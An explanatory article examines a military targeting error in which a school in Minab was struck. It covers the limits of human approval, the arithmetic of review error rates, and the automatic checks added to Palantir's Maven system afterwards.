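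Congress heard a similar concern on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published the ship story. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A person who clicks "approve" satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but the rule protects civilians only if that person has the time, information and authority to say no.

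### A thousand targets a day

Nobody has published the rate of targeting errors that survive review, but if it were 1%, 1,000 targets a day would include ten wrong ones. The Decoder reports that The Wall Street Journal put the number of targets hit in the first days of the war at more than 3,000, which would include about 30 wrong ones at the same rate. Some of these would be empty buildings or disused depots rather than schools, and hitting them would waste a missile but might kill nobody.

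An error rate of 1% can result from checks that look strict. Suppose 5% of database entries are wrong, so 50 of 1,000 targets should not be on the list, and three separate reviews each catch 80% of the errors.

| How the three reviews work | Wrong targets left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Each uses different evidence, and their misses are independent | 0.4 |
| All rely on the same database entry and miss the same errors | 10 |

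The second row is closer to what seems to have happened in Minab. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the DIA's outdated label could not have found the underlying mistake. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same label would make little difference, but giving one reviewer a recent photograph might help a great deal.

One civilian-harm specialist reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. According to Erfan, cuts of about 90% had left fewer than 20 people doing this work across the Pentagon. But not every target needed a long review on the first day, because most fixed targets were on lists before the war, when a small team could have worked through them over months, starting with the oldest entries.

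Commanders could also estimate the error rate before a campaign by closely checking a random sample of targets. If ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong target, and a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance. Finding a school in the sample would be a good reason to delay strikes on the rest of the list.

The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Just Security describes this duty as binding on all states by custom. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but a shortage of time is a weaker excuse when commanders choose the pace. The base in Minab was also a fixed site, and commercial images showed that part of it had become a school.

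### Automatic checks and the changes after Minab

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

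Palantir describes one addition as a way to find inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan sees this as a fix for the gap that the company said was not its responsibility. The addition shows that such a check was possible, which makes it harder to excuse the military for not asking for it sooner, but it does not prove that the earlier product was faulty.

The simplest check needs no language model. If each record has an expiry date, a program can block a target from the final list once its record has expired. People in a hurry can overlook a warning, but the block stays in place unless a named commander overrides it and gives a reason. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times suggest another check: automatically comparing each target with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

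Language models could help with the harder comparisons, for example by pointing out that the 2019 note, the database entry and a local business listing disagree. In legal studies, similar checks also raised false alarms. When Demir accepted an answer only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell by about half, but more questions went to human reviewers unnecessarily. The citation checkers tested by Liu and colleagues flagged many genuine cases as false when the case database was incomplete.

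An automatic check can catch most wrong targets but also flag many correct ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the check flags nine of them along with 99 of the 990 correct ones.

| | Targets to examine | Staff time at two hours each | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic check, staff examine everything | 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 0 |
| Staff examine only flagged targets | 108 | 216 hours | 1 |
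| Staff ignore the flags | 0 | None | 10 |

The table generously assumes that a two-hour examination always finds the error. Even so, the check would reduce the work from about 250 people on an eight-hour shift to 27. But only one flag in 12 would point to a real mistake, so tired staff might start to dismiss the flags, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings about old data. The one wrong target that the software missed would also look safer because it had passed the check. A military that adds automatic checks should therefore keep examining a random sample of the targets they clear.

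An enemy could falsify public information, for example by listing a command post as a clinic on a map service or removing a real school from it. A mismatch between public information and a target's recorded status should therefore lead someone to look at recent images, but should not change that status by itself.

Even with the new functions, Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a false entry that it flags could still mislead another command unless a person corrects the original. Connecting MIDB to the tool that held the 2019 note, and assigning someone to act on such notes, would have addressed the error more directly than improving the search.

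The people who design the next checks need to know what those involved in the strike saw on their screens and why they went ahead. Investigators have interviewed service members connected with it, but sources told CNN's Cohen in July that Central Command had restricted those interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.
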